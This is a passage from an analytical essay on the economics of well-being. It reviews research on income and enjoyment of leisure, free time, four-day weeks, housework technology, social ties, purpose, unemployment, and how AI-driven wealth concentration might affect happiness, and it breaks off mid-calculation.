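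He offers two explanations for the flat line. Money may be little use at work, because people can't pay a manager to be kinder. Or it may help at work too, but better-paid jobs may bring enough stress and responsibility to cancel the benefit. His results favour the second explanation. Income earned by someone else in the household was associated with greater happiness both at work and outside it. Among people with the same household income, those who earned a smaller share of it were happier at work.

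A spouse's salary, like a pension or a basic income, doesn't depend on a person's current job. If the pattern is causal, a fixed income should improve people's working days as well as their weekends. But people with well-paid partners may differ from other people in ways besides income. They can also afford to choose pleasant jobs over better-paid ones, which would itself be a benefit of the money. A generous basic income could offer the same benefit.

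### Who enjoys free time most?

American time diaries show a similar split. In *Not all leisure is created equal*, Gautham, Hetschko and Howley (2024) used largely the same diaries in which Kudrna and Kushlev had found almost no link between income and happiness, but separated leisure from other activities. Richer people were happier during leisure, such as watching television, reading, sport or seeing friends. During other activities they were, if anything, less happy, mainly because of paid work.

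The split helps explain why Kudrna and Kushlev found so little, because a gain in leisure and a loss at work can cancel out in an average over the whole day. The loss at work is less certain, because when Gautham and colleagues subtracted bad feelings from happiness, the link with income remained during leisure but disappeared the rest of the time.

Both effects are small. Gautham and colleagues say that doubling a person's income goes with 0.04 SD more happiness during leisure. But that figure is their estimate for log income, so if they used the natural logarithm, doubling income goes with only about 0.03 SD more. Happiness during leisure rises from the poorest fifth of households to the middle fifth, but no further from there to the richest fifth.

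Richer people can buy better leisure. They watch almost eight hours less television a week than poor people and spend more time on sport and reading. But differences in what people did and whom they did it with account for only about 18% of the link between income and enjoyment of leisure, even when the researchers divided leisure into 82 activities. Another 10% comes from richer people having less leisure, which makes each hour a little more enjoyable.

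Gautham and colleagues think most of the rest comes from money worries. A parent worried about paying the rent may enjoy the same film less than her neighbour does. How stressed people felt during the day accounts for 23% of the link, and their score on the Cantril ladder for another 50%. The 23% is reasonable evidence for this explanation, but the 50% is much weaker evidence because a low ladder score can reflect a bad marriage or poor health as easily as unpaid bills. In the 2025 version of the paper, they still attribute the effect largely to mental stress.

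Jachimowicz, Mo and colleagues (2021), in *Income More Reliably Predicts Frequent Than Intense Happiness*, put more weight on what people do. In a survey of 1,290 Americans, those with higher incomes felt happy more often (a correlation of 0.13), but not clearly more intensely (0.05). The researchers argue that this is partly because poorer people spend more of their leisure passively, watching television or relaxing. They think people get used to these activities quickly, whereas exercise or seeing friends keeps improving their mood a little. Both accounts can be true, since tired and worried people may have little energy for anything but television.

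Poor Americans have more leisure than rich ones, and some economists count this as partial compensation for their lower incomes. Gautham and colleagues tested this idea by multiplying each person's hours of leisure by how happy the person felt during them. Measured this way, the poor's advantage was half as large as their advantage in hours. When the researchers also accounted for bad feelings, no clear advantage remained.

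### How much free time is best?

Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield studied free time and well-being in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (2021). They used time diaries from 21,736 Americans in 2012 and 2013, added up the hours each person spent on things they chose to do, and compared the total with the person's score on the ladder. Well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, stayed level, and began to fall after about five.

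This finding doesn't justify recommending two to five hours of free time a day. Each person filled in a diary for only one day, so a nurse who reported on her day off looks like someone who usually has a lot of free time. Many people with eight free hours on a weekday are unemployed or ill, which lowers well-being, and statistical controls may not fully remove that effect. The rise in well-being at the low end is easier to believe, because people with only half an hour to themselves usually want more.

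Sharif and colleagues also ran experiments in which they randomly assigned people to imagine having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of free time every day for at least six months. People expected to be less happy with 15 minutes or seven hours than with three and a half. They expected to feel more stressed with 15 minutes and unproductive with seven hours. Because the assignment was random, differences in health or employment can't explain the answers. But people were only predicting how they would feel, and someone with a full-time job may be bad at guessing how she would fill seven free hours a day.

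The effect of free time depends on how people use it. In another of the experiments, some people imagined spending their free hours on hobbies or exercise that felt worthwhile, and others imagined wasting them. People who imagined wasting seven hours expected to be worse off than those with a moderate amount of free time, but people who imagined seven worthwhile hours did not. This fits the finding that sense of purpose rose among retired Americans who had left jobs they disliked, even though they had far more than five free hours a day.

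*Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment* (Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who see leisure as a waste of time enjoy it less. In one study, they got less enjoyment from four funny videos shown in the middle of some tedious tasks. They were also more often stressed, anxious and depressed, according to *I Studied People Who Think Leisure Is a Waste of Time* (2021), an account by one of the researchers reprinted by Naked Capitalism. Depression can make leisure feel pointless, so the belief may be partly a symptom.

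Unemployment gives people a lot of free time at once. Chadi and Hetschko (2025), in *Income or leisure*, followed Germans who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed. They are useful to study because a closure has little to do with any one worker's health or character. Those who stayed out of work became more satisfied with their free time and family life, so the extra hours are worth something even to people who didn't ask for them.

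Unemployed people are nevertheless much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and Gautham and colleagues cite earlier studies in which they also enjoyed their leisure less. In one of those studies, by Knabe and colleagues in 2010, unemployed Germans felt about as good over a whole day as employed ones, because they did more pleasant things during the hours when employed people were at work. More free time can thus make a person's day feel better without making up for the effect of losing a job on her life satisfaction.

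### Paying someone else to do the chores

People can use money to buy free time. In *Buying Time Promotes Happiness*, Whillans, Dunn and colleagues (2017) gave 60 working adults in Vancouver $40 on each of two weekends. One weekend they had to spend it on something that saved them time, such as a cleaner or meal delivery, and the other weekend on a material object. They reported better moods and felt less short of time at the end of the day when they had bought time than when they had bought an object.

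The experiment is small and measured feelings only on the day of the purchase, so it can't show whether a weekly cleaner would still make people happier after a year. Whillans and colleagues also surveyed more than 6,000 people in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands. Those who paid to save time were more satisfied with their lives than people on similar incomes who didn't. The survey covers many more people than the experiment but is weaker evidence that buying time raises satisfaction, since well-organised people may be both more satisfied and more likely to hire help.

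Few people seem to think of buying time. When Whillans and colleagues asked 98 working adults how they would spend an extra $40, only 2% mentioned anything that would save time. Almost half of the 818 Dutch millionaires surveyed spent nothing to avoid tasks they disliked.

Becker's theory helps to sort out who is making a mistake. At $19 an hour, a $40 purchase is worth it if it saves at least

40 / 19 ≈ 2.1 hours.

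A cleaner might do about two hours' work for $40. At that price, a typical earner would roughly break even by hiring one, unless she particularly hates cleaning. Someone who values her time at $60 an hour would gain about $80, while a pensioner with plenty of time would do better to keep the $40. It is harder to explain why the millionaires do their own ironing, though some may enjoy it or dislike having strangers in the house.

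Buying time also can't work for everyone at once, because someone else has to do the work, such as a cleaner who works on Saturday morning so that the customer has it free.

### A four-day week on full pay

Employers can give workers more free time without cutting their pay. In *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (2025), Fan, Schor and colleagues surveyed 2,896 employees of 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries before and after a six-month trial of a four-day week at unchanged pay. Before the trial, the organisations spent some weeks looking for ways to work more efficiently, such as cutting meetings.

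Burnout fell during the trial, while job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved. Employees at twelve companies that kept their usual hours showed no such pattern. Employees whose own hours fell the most also improved the most, as one would expect if the free time caused the improvement. Better sleep, less fatigue and more confidence in doing the job well accounted for much of the change.

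The gains are larger than the market value of the time would suggest. Suppose a four-day week frees five hours for someone on $50,000 a year. At $19 an hour, that is worth about $4,900 a year. On the worldwide curve, an equal rise in income would bring

0.4 × ln(54,900 / 50,000) ≈ 0.04 points

on the ladder, which is too little to show up in a study of this size. Either a third day off is worth much more to tired employees than a few minutes saved on a taxi, or something besides the free time made them feel better.

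There are good reasons to suspect the second. The organisations volunteered rather than being chosen at random, so their managers probably cared about their staff and believed the scheme would work. A hospital ward or warehouse that can't cut its hours by a fifth was unlikely to sign up. Employees may also have enjoyed having fewer meetings, regardless of the extra time off. They knew what the trial was testing, and had good reason to give answers that would help them keep their Fridays off.

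Laws that shorten the working week avoid some of these problems because they also apply to firms that would never have volunteered. South Korea moved from a six-day to a five-day week in stages from 2004, starting with large firms. *Work Shorter, Be Happier?* (Rudolf, 2014) found that Koreans became more satisfied with their hours but not with their jobs or their lives, perhaps because employers expected the same work in less time. *Does Labor Legislation Benefit Workers?* (Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee, 2017) examined similar reforms in Japan and South Korea and concluded that life satisfaction may have risen among the workers most affected.

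The legal reforms therefore suggest a smaller benefit than the voluntary trials do. The benefit probably depends largely on whether workloads fall along with hours. The volunteers planned for workloads to fall, while the Korean firms had to shorten hours even if they had found no work to cut.

### Does labour-saving technology save time?

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that by 2030 people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. Productivity has grown faster than he expected, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Getting Out of the Rat Race* points out, but most full-time employees in rich countries still work 35 to 40 hours or more.

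Keynes was less wrong than he looks, because people took much of their extra free time at the beginning and end of life. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year from age 22 to 65 works about 79,000 hours. If she dies at 85, that averages 23 hours a week from her 20th birthday to her death.

That is still well above 15, and Keynes described one reason. He thought people have some needs regardless of what others have, and other needs that they satisfy by rising above others, and that the second kind might have no limit. If families use their higher incomes to outbid one another for the same houses, they can become far more productive without feeling able to work less. But people also spend more on heart surgery, foreign travel and warm houses, which they may reasonably prefer to a shorter week.

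Institutions matter too. The Institute for New Economic Thinking compared 17 European countries and the United States from 1983 to 2019, and found that shorter hours were associated with lower income inequality, coordinated wage bargaining and well-developed public services. A union can bargain for everyone at once, so that no worker has to risk her promotion by asking for a 25-hour week on her own. The comparison can't prove that any of these conditions shortened the working week, since countries that value leisure may also vote for public services.

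Housework shows that a machine can do a job faster without saving anyone much time. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food spread through American homes in the twentieth century. At first, women gained little free time because people came to expect cleaner floors, whiter shirts and more elaborate meals. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American housewives without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

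Becker's theory makes this less surprising. Suppose a load of washing takes four hours by hand and one hour by machine. Clean clothes now take a quarter of the time, so people want more of them. A family that used to wash one load a week and now washes two saves two hours. If it washes four, it saves no time but has more clean clothes. The family is better off if its members enjoy the extra clean clothes. But if they only want to look as clean as their neighbours, who have also bought a machine, everyone does as much work as before and has the same standing.

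Another explanation, besides higher standards, comes from the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that many housewives took over work that servants and commercial laundries had done before. The machines therefore saved time partly for servants and laundry workers rather than for housewives.

Housework did eventually take less time. In 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of it a week, more than mothers and fathers together do now, according to Stevenson. In 2011 mothers did 18 hours and fathers did 10, according to the Pew Research Center study she cites. Much of the time that mothers saved went into paid work, and women's participation in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. Stevenson thinks this took a change in what people expected of women as well as better machines.

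She expects artificial intelligence to do the same in offices, raising output and standards and shortening deadlines before it reliably frees any time. One difference is that a housewife with a washing machine could decide for herself when the shirts were clean enough, whereas an employee who finishes a day's work by noon gets the afternoon off only if her employer agrees.

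## How do social ties and purpose compare with money?

People probably enjoy a free afternoon more when a friend is free too. Richer people report higher well-being, and so do people with close relationships and a sense of purpose. Researchers have tried to compare the size of these links.

### Someone to count on

In its worldwide surveys, Gallup asks people whether they have friends or relatives who would help them if they were in trouble. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, used the answers to help explain why average ladder scores differ between 155 countries. They held constant healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. One unit of log GDP per person then went with 0.297 ladder points, so doubling GDP goes with

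0.297 × 0.693 ≈ 0.21 points.

The figure for support, 2.82 points, compares a country where everyone has someone to count on with one where nobody does. A more realistic difference, such as 90% of people having support instead of 80%, goes with 0.28 points. GDP per person would have to be about 2.6 times as high to match that.

Like Oparina and colleagues' adjusted estimates, this comparison understates the effect of money because it leaves out any benefit that comes through better health or stronger support. If we use the simple gap between rich and poor countries, about 0.75 points per unit of log income, a 46% rise in GDP would match the same 10-point rise in support.

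People who are content may also rate their friends' support more highly. To check for this, Helliwell and colleagues randomly split each country's respondents in two and used one half's answers about support to explain the other half's ladder scores. The effect of support shrank by less than 6%. This check deals with differences in individual mood, but it doesn't address the possibility that people in some countries may be more positive about everything.

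Shared meals are easier to count than friends. *Sharing meals is associated with greater wellbeing* (De Neve, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gallup survey of more than 150,000 people in 142 countries and territories. Respondents reported how many lunches and how many dinners they had eaten with someone they knew in the past seven days. People who had eaten every meal alone averaged 4.9 on the ladder, and people who had shared one meal averaged 5.2. That gap is about as large as the one associated with doubling a person's income. In an earlier version, *Sharing meals with others* (De Neve, Dugan and colleagues, 2025), people who had shared thirteen meals averaged 6.1.

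The link remained after De Neve and colleagues allowed for income, employment, household size and whether people had been short of money for food. They also report that shared meals explain more of the variation in ladder scores than income does, but the comparison isn't fair. They measured income by which fifth of their own country's income distribution people were in, so a Kenyan and a Norwegian in the top fifth count as equally rich. This leaves out the huge income differences between countries, while the count of meals includes differences between countries in how often people eat together.

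### Putting a price on a friend

Economists sometimes turn such comparisons into money. They estimate how much a relationship adds to life satisfaction and how much income adds, then work out what rise in income would add the same amount. If the relationship adds *g* points and a unit of log income adds *β* points, a person with income *y* would need an income of

y × e^(g/β)

to be as satisfied without the relationship. Suppose someone on $50,000 has a friendship that adds 0.3 points. The table shows how its price depends on the estimate of *β*.

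| Source of the income estimate | Points per unit of log income | Income needed without the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery winners | About 0.72 | $76,000 |
| Worldwide comparison of richer and poorer people | 0.4 | $106,000 |
| Layard and De Neve's working figure | 0.3 | $136,000 |
| The same people followed from year to year | About 0.06 | $7.4 million |

The friendship adds 0.3 points in every row, but the extra income needed to add as much ranges from $26,000 a year to more than $7 million. Errors in reported income shrink *β* and so inflate this amount.

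The best-known figure comes from Powdthavee (2008), who estimated in *Putting a price tag on friends, relatives, and neighbours* that seeing friends, relatives and neighbours more often was worth up to £85,000 a year. He used a British survey that follows the same people over time, a kind of data that gives the lowest estimates of income's effect on well-being. In 2010 he tried to correct for errors in reported income and for reverse causation, and found an income effect almost twice as large. If the value of social contact is calculated simply by dividing its effect by that of income, the larger income effect would cut that value by almost half.

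Close friendships have no market price to check these figures against. The figures support the claim that relationships matter a lot compared with ordinary differences in income, but the amounts in pounds and dollars mean little.

### Do friends make people happy, or do happy people make friends?

Cheerful people are better company and probably get invited to dinner more often. De Neve and colleagues think that eating with others probably makes people happier and that happier people also eat with others more, but they can't say which effect is stronger.

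The most famous long-run evidence comes from the Harvard Study of Adult Development, which began in 1938. It followed 268 Harvard students and 456 boys from poor parts of Boston for the rest of their lives. Its director, Robert Waldinger, and his colleague Marc Schulz argue in *The Good Life* (2023) that good relationships do more than anything else to keep people happy and healthy. Waldinger reports that the men most satisfied with their relationships at 50 were the healthiest at 80, and that this satisfaction predicted their health better than cholesterol did.

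The study's great strength is that the researchers recorded relationships decades before the outcomes. But the original participants were all white American men, and the Harvard students were picked partly because they seemed healthy and promising. Other factors could also have affected both their relationships and their health. George Vaillant, who ran the study for decades, found that heavy drinking was a cause of many of the divorces, and it also damages health. The study therefore can't show how having a friend would have changed a lonely man's life.

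Using a German survey, Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2018) studied 582 people who had named something they could do to become more satisfied with their lives. Those who had named something social, such as spending more time with friends and family, became more satisfied over the next year than those with other plans. They also socialised more, which accounted for part of the difference. But the researchers didn't assign the plans at random, and people who planned to see more of their friends already had friends, which may also have contributed to the difference.

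Experiments can show whether small amounts of company make people happier. Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder (2014) randomly assigned some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger on the train and others to sit alone. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey, although other commuters predicted the opposite. Seth Margolis and Sonja Lyubomirsky (2020) asked students to be talkative and assertive for one week and quiet and reserved for another. The students' well-being rose in the talkative week and fell in the quiet one. In a similar trial by Rowan Jacques-Hamilton and colleagues (2019), introverts gained less and found the effort tiring. Participants in these experiments knew how they were supposed to behave, so they may have guessed how they were expected to feel and answered accordingly.

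Trials with lonely people matter more for policy. In 2020 Maninder Kahlon and colleagues randomly assigned 240 Texans, most of them elderly clients of a meal-delivery charity, to receive regular phone calls from young volunteers or no calls. After four weeks, those who got calls were less lonely, depressed and anxious than those who did not. Many other programmes have smaller effects. Christopher Masi and colleagues (2011) pooled 20 randomised trials and found that the programmes reduced loneliness by about 0.2 SD on average. Programmes that helped people question their expectation of rejection worked better than those that only gave them more chances to meet others, which had little effect.

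Company therefore improves how people feel, at least for hours or weeks. No good experiment has tested whether it raises life satisfaction for years, because researchers can't randomly assign marriages or old friendships. By contrast, the Swedish lottery shows that money produces a lasting gain in life satisfaction but no clear gain in happiness. Part of the 0.3-point gap between people who share a meal and people who don't must come from other differences between them, so it isn't safe to conclude that sharing one dinner a week improves well-being as much as doubling a salary.

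### Does money crowd out company?

If richer people had fewer or weaker social ties, they would lose some of what they gain from their money. A poor family may need a neighbour to mind a sick child, while a rich one can hire someone. In *Social Class and Social Worlds*, Bianchi and Vohs (2016) tested whether people who need less help also spend less time with others.

They first used a survey of 29,399 Americans from 1974 to 2012. They compared people one standard deviation above the average income with people one standard deviation below it, allowing for age, marriage, working hours and other differences. The richer group spent 5.8 fewer evenings a year with relatives and 10.3 fewer with neighbours, but 6.5 more with friends, or about ten fewer sociable evenings in total. The pattern was similar among people who lived alone, and moving away from home didn't explain why richer people socialised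 less.

In time diaries from another 88,627 Americans, people on about $105,000 spent about 10 minutes more a day alone than people on about $12,000 after adjustment for age and marriage, according to Business Insider. Before adjustment, richer people spent less time alone and more with their families. Bianchi and Vohs found that age and marriage entirely explained this pattern, since married people have higher household incomes and are less often alone.

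Whether to adjust for marriage depends on the question. If money helps people marry or stay married, the extra company is one of its benefits, and adjusting for marriage leaves that benefit out of the comparison. With or without the adjustment, the difference is small for such a large gap in income.

More time alone isn't always a loss. Bianchi told KRCU Public Radio (2016) that researchers still know little about why richer people socialise less, and that money may let them avoid relatives they don't get on with. Loneliness means feeling that one has less company than one wants, so a person can be alone without being lonely. Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend time with over their lives?* notes that Americans spend more time alone as they age, but aren't necessarily lonelier.

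Time diaries from 2025 show little difference in how long well-paid and badly paid workers socialise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that full-time employees in the lowest-paid quarter spent 33 minutes a day socialising, those in the two middle quarters spent 32 and 34, and those in the highest-paid quarter spent 29. In the German trial, people who received €1,200 a month spent more time with friends than the control group did, so having more money doesn't always reduce time with other people. High pay may reduce it when it comes with long hours.

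### The fall in time with friends

Americans as a whole socialise less than they used to. The average was 45 minutes a day twenty years ago and is now 35, according to Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*. Among people aged 15 to 24, it fell from an hour to 35 minutes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 30% of people did any socialising on an average day in 2025, down from 38% in 2015, while time spent on games and leisure computing rose from 25 minutes to 37. (The 2025 figures lack six weeks of autumn diaries because of a government shutdown.)

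A chart from HHS, the US health department, shows a steeper fall in time with friends, from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. Many people avoided meeting in 2020 because of the pandemic, but Stevenson points out that most of the fall had happened before then. The Bureau's figures also measure something different, because they count only a person's main activity, so an hour at a restaurant with friends counts as eating.

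Americans also eat alone more often than they used to. In 2023, 26% of adults had eaten all their meals alone the day before, over 50% more than in 2003. The rise was steepest among young adults, although its size is less certain. De Neve and colleagues put it at more than 180% for people aged 25 to 34 in the 2025 version and at around 90% for young adults in the 2026 version. The increase in people living alone explains only 17% of the overall rise. Married couples ate together as often as before, but they ate with people from outside their home less often.

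Rising incomes can't explain much of this. Bianchi and Vohs's estimates imply that a unit of log income goes with about 6.4 fewer sociable evenings a year. If incomes rose by a third over the twenty years, that would account for

6.4 × ln(1.33) ≈ 1.8 evenings a year.

A fall of 10 minutes a day comes to about 60 hours a year, or some 20 evenings of three hours each.

The effect on average well-being may also be smaller than the headlines suggest. Americans who ate all their meals alone the previous day scored 0.5 points lower on the ladder than those who had company. The share eating alone rose by about 9 percentage points. Even if eating alone caused the whole gap, the increase would have lowered the national average by only

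0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05 points,

about as much as an 11% fall in everyone's income on the worldwide curve. The loss would be much larger for the people who lost their company, and meals are only one part of social life.

The share of young adults worldwide with no one they could count on also rose by 39% between 2006 and 2023, to 19%, according to SDSN's *World Happiness Report 2025* (2025). Yet Helliwell and colleagues find that people under 25 became happier in 85 of 136 countries between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their happiness scores fell by an average of 0.86 points. Weaker ties may be part of the reason in those four countries, but in most others something else must have more than made up for any loss of support.

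### Is life more meaningful in poor countries?

Gallup has asked people in 132 countries whether they feel their lives have "an important purpose or meaning". Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) compared the answers with national income. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning.

Oishi and Diener found that religion accounted for the difference. People in poor countries are more religious, and controlling for religiosity removed the link between low income and meaning. So poverty itself doesn't seem to make life meaningful. Growth could still reduce meaning indirectly if people became less religious as they grew richer, and controlling for religiosity would hide that loss. The question also allowed only yes or no, so the answers can't show whether people who said yes in Togo and in Denmark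 felt the same depth of purpose.

Answers to other questions about purpose and engagement vary less with national income. Stevenson finds little relationship between a country's GDP per person and whether its people felt proud of something they had done the day before, felt bored, or had done something interesting.

Since 2024, Japan's government has collected more detailed answers by asking people to rate their *ikigai* from 0 to 10. The word roughly means what makes life worth living, which may be a grandchild, a choir or a craft as easily as a job. According to Stevenson, richer Japanese people report somewhat more ikigai, but income is linked much more weakly to ikigai than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community matter much more than income. People with low ikigai were much more likely to take little or no part in such activities.

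This is the opposite of the pattern between countries, where meaning was higher in poorer countries. Both results are compatible with income having little direct effect on purpose. A raise does not in itself bring someone into a group such as a choir, and if she works every evening to earn it, she may have to leave a choir she already belongs to. But the Japanese figures don't prove that joining a choir creates ikigai, because people who already feel that life is worthwhile may be more likely to join.

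### What a job supplies besides pay

For many people, work is the main source of both social contact and purpose. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction considerably more than an equal fall in income from another cause, so a job is worth more than its pay.

De Neve and colleagues put the gap in ladder scores associated with unemployment at about twice the 0.3-point gap between sharing one meal and none, or roughly 0.6 points. Suppose a worker's household loses a third of its income when she loses her job. On the worldwide curve, that costs

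0.4 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.16 points,

which leaves about 0.44 points, nearly three-quarters of the total, for something other than money. The Swedish lottery estimate gives a larger loss from lower income, 0.29 points, but still leaves half the gap unexplained.

Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed German men over time and also found that unemployment reduced well-being much more through its non-monetary effects than through lost income. But a small estimate of income's effect makes the non-monetary effects look larger by comparison, just as it inflates the estimated monetary value of a friend. Andreas Knabe and Steffen Rätzel (2011) used people's long-run income instead of one year's and found a smaller but still substantial non-monetary effect.

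The social psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the classic account of what the unemployed lose. In the early 1930s, she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read but borrowed about half as many library books as before. Men walked slowly down the main street and struggled to say what they had done all day. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, a place in society and a reason to be active.

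Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) came close to the best test of her idea, which would give some people a job and others the same money without work. They studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had few other chances to work. Those given paid work gained more in psychological well-being than those given only cash, and 66% of the workers said they would carry on without pay. The work lasted only a couple of months. Almost any occupation may be welcome in a refugee camp, so the effect could be smaller in a city with plenty to do.

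People may not need to work many hours to get these benefits. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed more than 70,000 British adults and found that moving from unemployment into paid work of eight hours or less a week was associated with better mental health. Longer hours brought no clear further gain. People who find such jobs may already be recovering, but the result suggests that having a job matters more for mental health than working full time.

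The main reply to Jahoda is that work matters so much because other people expect it. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed British men were less unhappy where more people around them were unemployed, even though jobs must have been harder to find there. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive (2004) used a Swiss vote on cutting unemployment benefits to measure how strongly each community believed that people should work, and found that unemployed people were less satisfied where that belief was stronger. This explanation also fits the relief that long-term unemployed Germans felt on retiring, since their daily lives hardly changed.

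Stigma is probably only part of the explanation. Most people in Marienthal were out of work, so few can have felt like outsiders, yet their days still lost their structure. Retired people often do well without jobs, but they have had decades to make friends and find interests, and most of their friends have stopped working too. If artificial intelligence put many people out of work at once, they might feel less ashamed than today's unemployed, but they would still need something to structure their days.

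## What would AI-driven concentrations of wealth do to well-being?

Artificial intelligence has so far put few people out of work, but it has helped make shareholders much richer. Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire when SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026 (Stateline, *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, 2026).

### Who has gained so far

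In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989. The poorer half held 2.3%. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) attributes this concentration mainly to share ownership. The top 1% own about 51% of company shares and mutual funds, so a rising stock market helps them far more than it helps people whose main asset is a mortgaged house.

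The very richest have gained fastest. The wealth of the top 0.1%, about 137,000 households, more than doubled from $13.4 trillion at the end of 2019 to nearly $28 trillion by mid-2026, before adjusting for inflation. The rest of the top 1% gained 68% over the same period. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, calculates that households in the top 0.1% had an average of $204 million each by mid-2026.

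It is less clear how much of this comes from AI. *Get used to the K-shaped economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports an estimate by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics that AI had raised American household wealth by more than 7%, mostly for people on high incomes. But the Fed's figures can't show who owns the AI firms, because the Fed assumes every wealth group holds the same mix of shares.

Workers' share of income has fallen to a record low. Pay and benefits made up 52.8% of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). On a measure that covers the whole economy, employees received 49.6% of income in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers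 Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees will likely receive less than half of income this year for the first time since records began in 1929.

AI can't explain much of the decline in labour's share of income. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall came before today's AI existed. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco attributes recent productivity gains mainly to older kinds of automation, cost-cutting and other investment. A falling share doesn't have to mean falling pay, because profits may be growing faster. Pay rose by 2.6% in the second quarter, though higher prices cancelled out roughly all of that.

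AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than its effect on employment. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Yet that same month Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said AI had displaced relatively few workers (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). This may be because freelance projects come with written instructions and don't include nursing or plumbing, and because firms take time to reorganise.

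AI may already be holding down pay. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study of 321 occupations by the investment firm Apollo. After 2023, real wages in the 11 occupations that use AI most grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly than in those that use it little. The gap was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while Apollo found no significant effect for the highest-paid quarter. Employment did not change significantly. But 11 occupations is a small group, and something else may have slowed their pay growth after 2023.

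Forecasts for the next decade differ. Oxford Economics expects the fortunes of rich and poor households to keep diverging until about 2035, and Daco sees no reason why labour's share should stop falling at 50%. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the widening gap within the top 1% looks more like the result of unusual recent shocks than of a deep change in the economy.

### Why it matters who gets the money

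Stevenson asks whether very large income gains from AI would make people happier and concludes that it depends on how widely the gains are shared. Because an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's well-being, average well-being could rise a lot if most people get a share of the gains, but will rise only slightly if a few people get nearly all of them.

Her argument doesn't depend on people disliking inequality, so it is consistent with the near-zero average effect of inequality on satisfaction. She thinks unequal growth may partly explain why Americans' happiness stagnated while average incomes rose, although she also blames weaker social ties.

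Stevenson also argues that even widely shared gains may not replace the sense of purpose that people lose along with their work. She compares this loss to what happened to American housewives after machines took over the heaviest housework. In 1963 the writer Betty Friedan described women who were busy all day but no longer felt that the work mattered, and called this "the problem that has no name". A translator who spent ten years learning her craft may feel the same when software produces an acceptable translation in seconds. Many of the housewives did find new sources of purpose, but often through paid work, which would be harder to find if AI could do most jobs.

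### The Engels pause

Stevenson's main historical warning comes from Britain's Industrial Revolution, when output per person rose between 1760 and 1840 while real wages stagnated or barely grew. The economic historian Robert Allen called this the Engels pause, after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep up with productivity only after mid-century.

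The worldwide curve suggests that if workers had shared fully in that growth, their well-being would have been about 0.13 points higher by 1840 (0.4 × ln(1.37)). Many never saw the benefit, since a child who entered a cotton mill at ten in 1790 would have been 60 when the pause ended. Life expectancy also stagnated until the 1870s, and coal smoke and poor sanitation made industrial cities especially deadly. Parliament began to respond with the Factory Act of 1833, which banned factory work for children under nine.

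Stevenson thinks AI could repeat the pattern, because a firm can copy a finished model at almost no cost. A few firms can then serve the whole market and keep much of the value before typical wages rise. Easy copying could also shorten the pause, since people can start using software in a day, whereas mills took years to build. Britain's pause in the early nineteenth century also coincided with a long war with France, rapid population growth and few working-class voters. Historians still disagree about how much wages rose, so the Engels pause is better evidence that such a delay is possible than a guide to how long one would last.

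### What if the top 1% took the whole gain?

A simple calculation shows how much distribution could matter. Suppose that each unit of log income adds 0.4 points of well-being, that the top 1% start with 20% of national income, and that AI doubles national income after inflation. Suppose also that incomes rise by the same percentage for everyone within the top 1%, and by a single, possibly different, percentage for everyone else.

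If everyone's income doubles, everyone gains about 0.277 points. Now suppose that the top 1% take the whole gain. If national income starts at 100, theirs rises from 20 to 120, or sixfold. Each of them gains 0.4 × ln(6), or about 0.72 points, but they are only one person in a hundred. The average therefore rises by

0.01 × 0.4 × ln(6) ≈ 0.007 points,

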